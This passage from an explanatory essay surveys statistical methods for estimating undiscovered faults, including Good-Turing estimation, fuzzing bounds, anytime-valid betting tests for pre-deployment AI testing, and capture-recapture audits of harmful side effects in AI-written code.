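The covariance measures how much the two counts vary together. Suppose items have 10 faults on average, and the checkers find 40% and 70% of them. The average counts are 4 and 7, and the covariance is 10 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so the formula gives 4 × 7 / 2.8 = 10. In Gadrich and Katriel's simulations of this case, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500. The method needs more items than capture-recapture because it uses less information.

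The formula also assumes that faults fall on items at random, following a Poisson distribution, so that the variance equals the average. But faults in AI-written code cluster, as the experiments with insecure surrounding code showed. If clustering makes the variance twice the average, the covariance doubles and the formula gives only half the true rate. The formula is therefore risky for this purpose unless the researchers can measure the clustering separately.

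### The chance that the next test finds something new

A developer deciding whether to release a program may care less about how many faults remain than about how likely someone is to meet one. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses that question:

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

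If we shuffle all the tests, the last one shows a new kind of fault only if no other test shows that kind. Every test is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last test shows a new kind of fault is the share of tests that show a kind seen only once in the whole set.

Suppose a team runs an agent on 1,000 tasks and inspects every change. It finds nine kinds of harmful side effect, three of them exactly once. The chance that the next task produces a tenth kind is about 3 in 1,000. The chance of any harm is higher, because the nine known kinds can happen again.

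The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare each kind is. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 16 percentage points for 1,000 tests and 1.6 points for 100,000. Actual errors are often much smaller, but the guarantee alone is too weak to support a claimed rate of 3 in 1,000.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this approach to fuzzing, in which a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs. He treated each input as an animal and each behaviour it triggers, such as a particular crash, as a species. He argued that even a run that finds no vulnerabilities can put an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. He was responding to Hamlet and Taylor, who had argued that such a run gives no confidence that the software has no vulnerabilities, however long it lasts. He tested the estimates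 on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found reasonably low bias, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results and so didn't sample at random.

That chance depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs, which may differ greatly from how people use the program. In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the same formula to reports from users who try a program before its release. If 40 defects appear exactly once among 1,000 reports, the estimated chance of encountering an undiscovered defect is 4%. They call this an upper bound because the formula treats every defect reported once as a sign of unseen defects, although some are ordinary defects that happened to come up only once.

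The bound holds only on average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true chance was 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true chance in 47% of the samples, so a team that needs 95% confidence has to add a margin for error.

The method also requires every report, including duplicates. If a bug tracker keeps one entry per defect, every defect appears to have been reported once, and the estimated chance that the next report is new becomes 100%. If the data include only users who encountered a defect, the 4% is the chance that the next report is new, not the chance that the next user encounters a new defect. If one user in 50 encounters a defect, the chance per user is 0.08%.

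The most serious limitation for undetected harm is that users can only report defects they notice. Good-Turing can estimate how often harms that haven't occurred yet will appear, but not how many have already occurred unnoticed.

Repairs can also make an old estimate invalid. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops 30% of users. After the repair, those users reach parts of the program they had never tried, and may find new defects there. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore describe their result as a snapshot of one version, and say the developer has to recalculate it after collecting more reports.

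### Stopping at any time

Testers often check results as they come in and stop when the numbers look good. This makes ordinary 95% limits unreliable, because each check gives the tester another chance to be misled by a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that remains valid however often the tester checks.

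The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler bets against the claim that each session still has at least a 1% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. The gambler's money grows by 1% after a session with no new kind of failure and shrinks by 99% after a session with one. If the claim is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so if it does, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

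Starting from the first session, this takes 302 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, almost the same number as the rule of 3/n gives for clean audit samples. In practice, new kinds of failure are common early on and would ruin the gambler. The full method therefore splits the money among bets with different sizes and start times, so it needs more sessions.

Li and colleagues tried the method on SWE-chat, the collection of real coding-agent sessions described earlier. It gave a tighter limit than a standard Good-Turing bound, even one designed for a single look at the data. They also adapted it to cases where the tested tasks differ from those expected in real use, and where an AI judge supplies some of the labels. The limit still depends on how the tester defines a new kind of failure. It will fall sooner if all file deletions count as one kind than if deleting a database and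 deleting a photograph count as two.

### Are there too many faults to count?

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited, so asking how many remain is a badly formed question. His main argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, such as being secure.

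He also points out that a vulnerability is a breach of a security policy, and policies differ. A server that answers requests from anyone on the internet may be working as intended or dangerously exposed, depending on what its owner wanted. On this view, companies should put less effort into finding the last vulnerability and more into quick repairs and systems that can withstand an attack.

Recent searches are still finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 in 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of repairs for only 629. This is consistent with Spring's view, but also with a large but finite number of vulnerabilities that AI has only begun to find.

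The theoretical argument is less convincing for a particular program. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can settle the question for all programs, but the complete list for a given program may still be short. Capture-recapture also estimates, at best, how many faults checkers of a certain kind could find under one agreed definition, which is a narrower goal than a complete list.

The chance of meeting an undiscovered fault can be small even if the number of faults is infinite. Suppose the most common kind of failure occurs in 1% of sessions, the next in 0.5%, the next in 0.25%, and so on forever. The chances add up to 2%. Once testers have found the five most common kinds, infinitely many remain, but the chance that the next session shows one of them is about 0.06%. Li and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this chance never rises as testing continues, and that it approaches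 zero.

This reply works for accidents but not for attacks. An attacker may go straight to a flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in a billion sessions. So a low chance of accidental discovery is little reassurance about a security hole, and Spring's practical advice is sound even if his theoretical argument isn't.

### Use on AI-written code

A limited search found no published capture-recapture estimate of the faults in AI-written code. The method of Li and colleagues comes closest, but it bounds the chance of new kinds of failure and doesn't estimate how many faults were overlooked.

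Calboreanu applied Chapman's formula to a research paper written with AI. ChatGPT found 12 problems in the draft, and Claude, which had written it, had noticed none of them. The formula gives an estimate of (0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12 problems in total. When one checker finds nothing, the formula always returns the other's count, so this estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT found everything. Claude also wasn't a second checker in the required sense, since it was writing the draft and would presumably have corrected any problem it noticed.

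A team could improve the random audit of merged changes described earlier by adding capture-recapture. Suppose two reviewers independently inspect the same 300 changes and find 10 and 9 harmful side effects, 5 of them in common. Together they have found 14, and Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 17, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 23. The estimated rate would rise from 4.7 to 5.8 harmful side effects per 100 changes.

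The calculation takes almost no extra work if the reviewers already work separately and keep their own lists. The result would be more informative if they used different methods, for example if one read the code while the other ran it and compared every file before and after. Two people who only read the code could both overlook the emptied sign-up file, and the overlap between their lists would not show that they had missed it.
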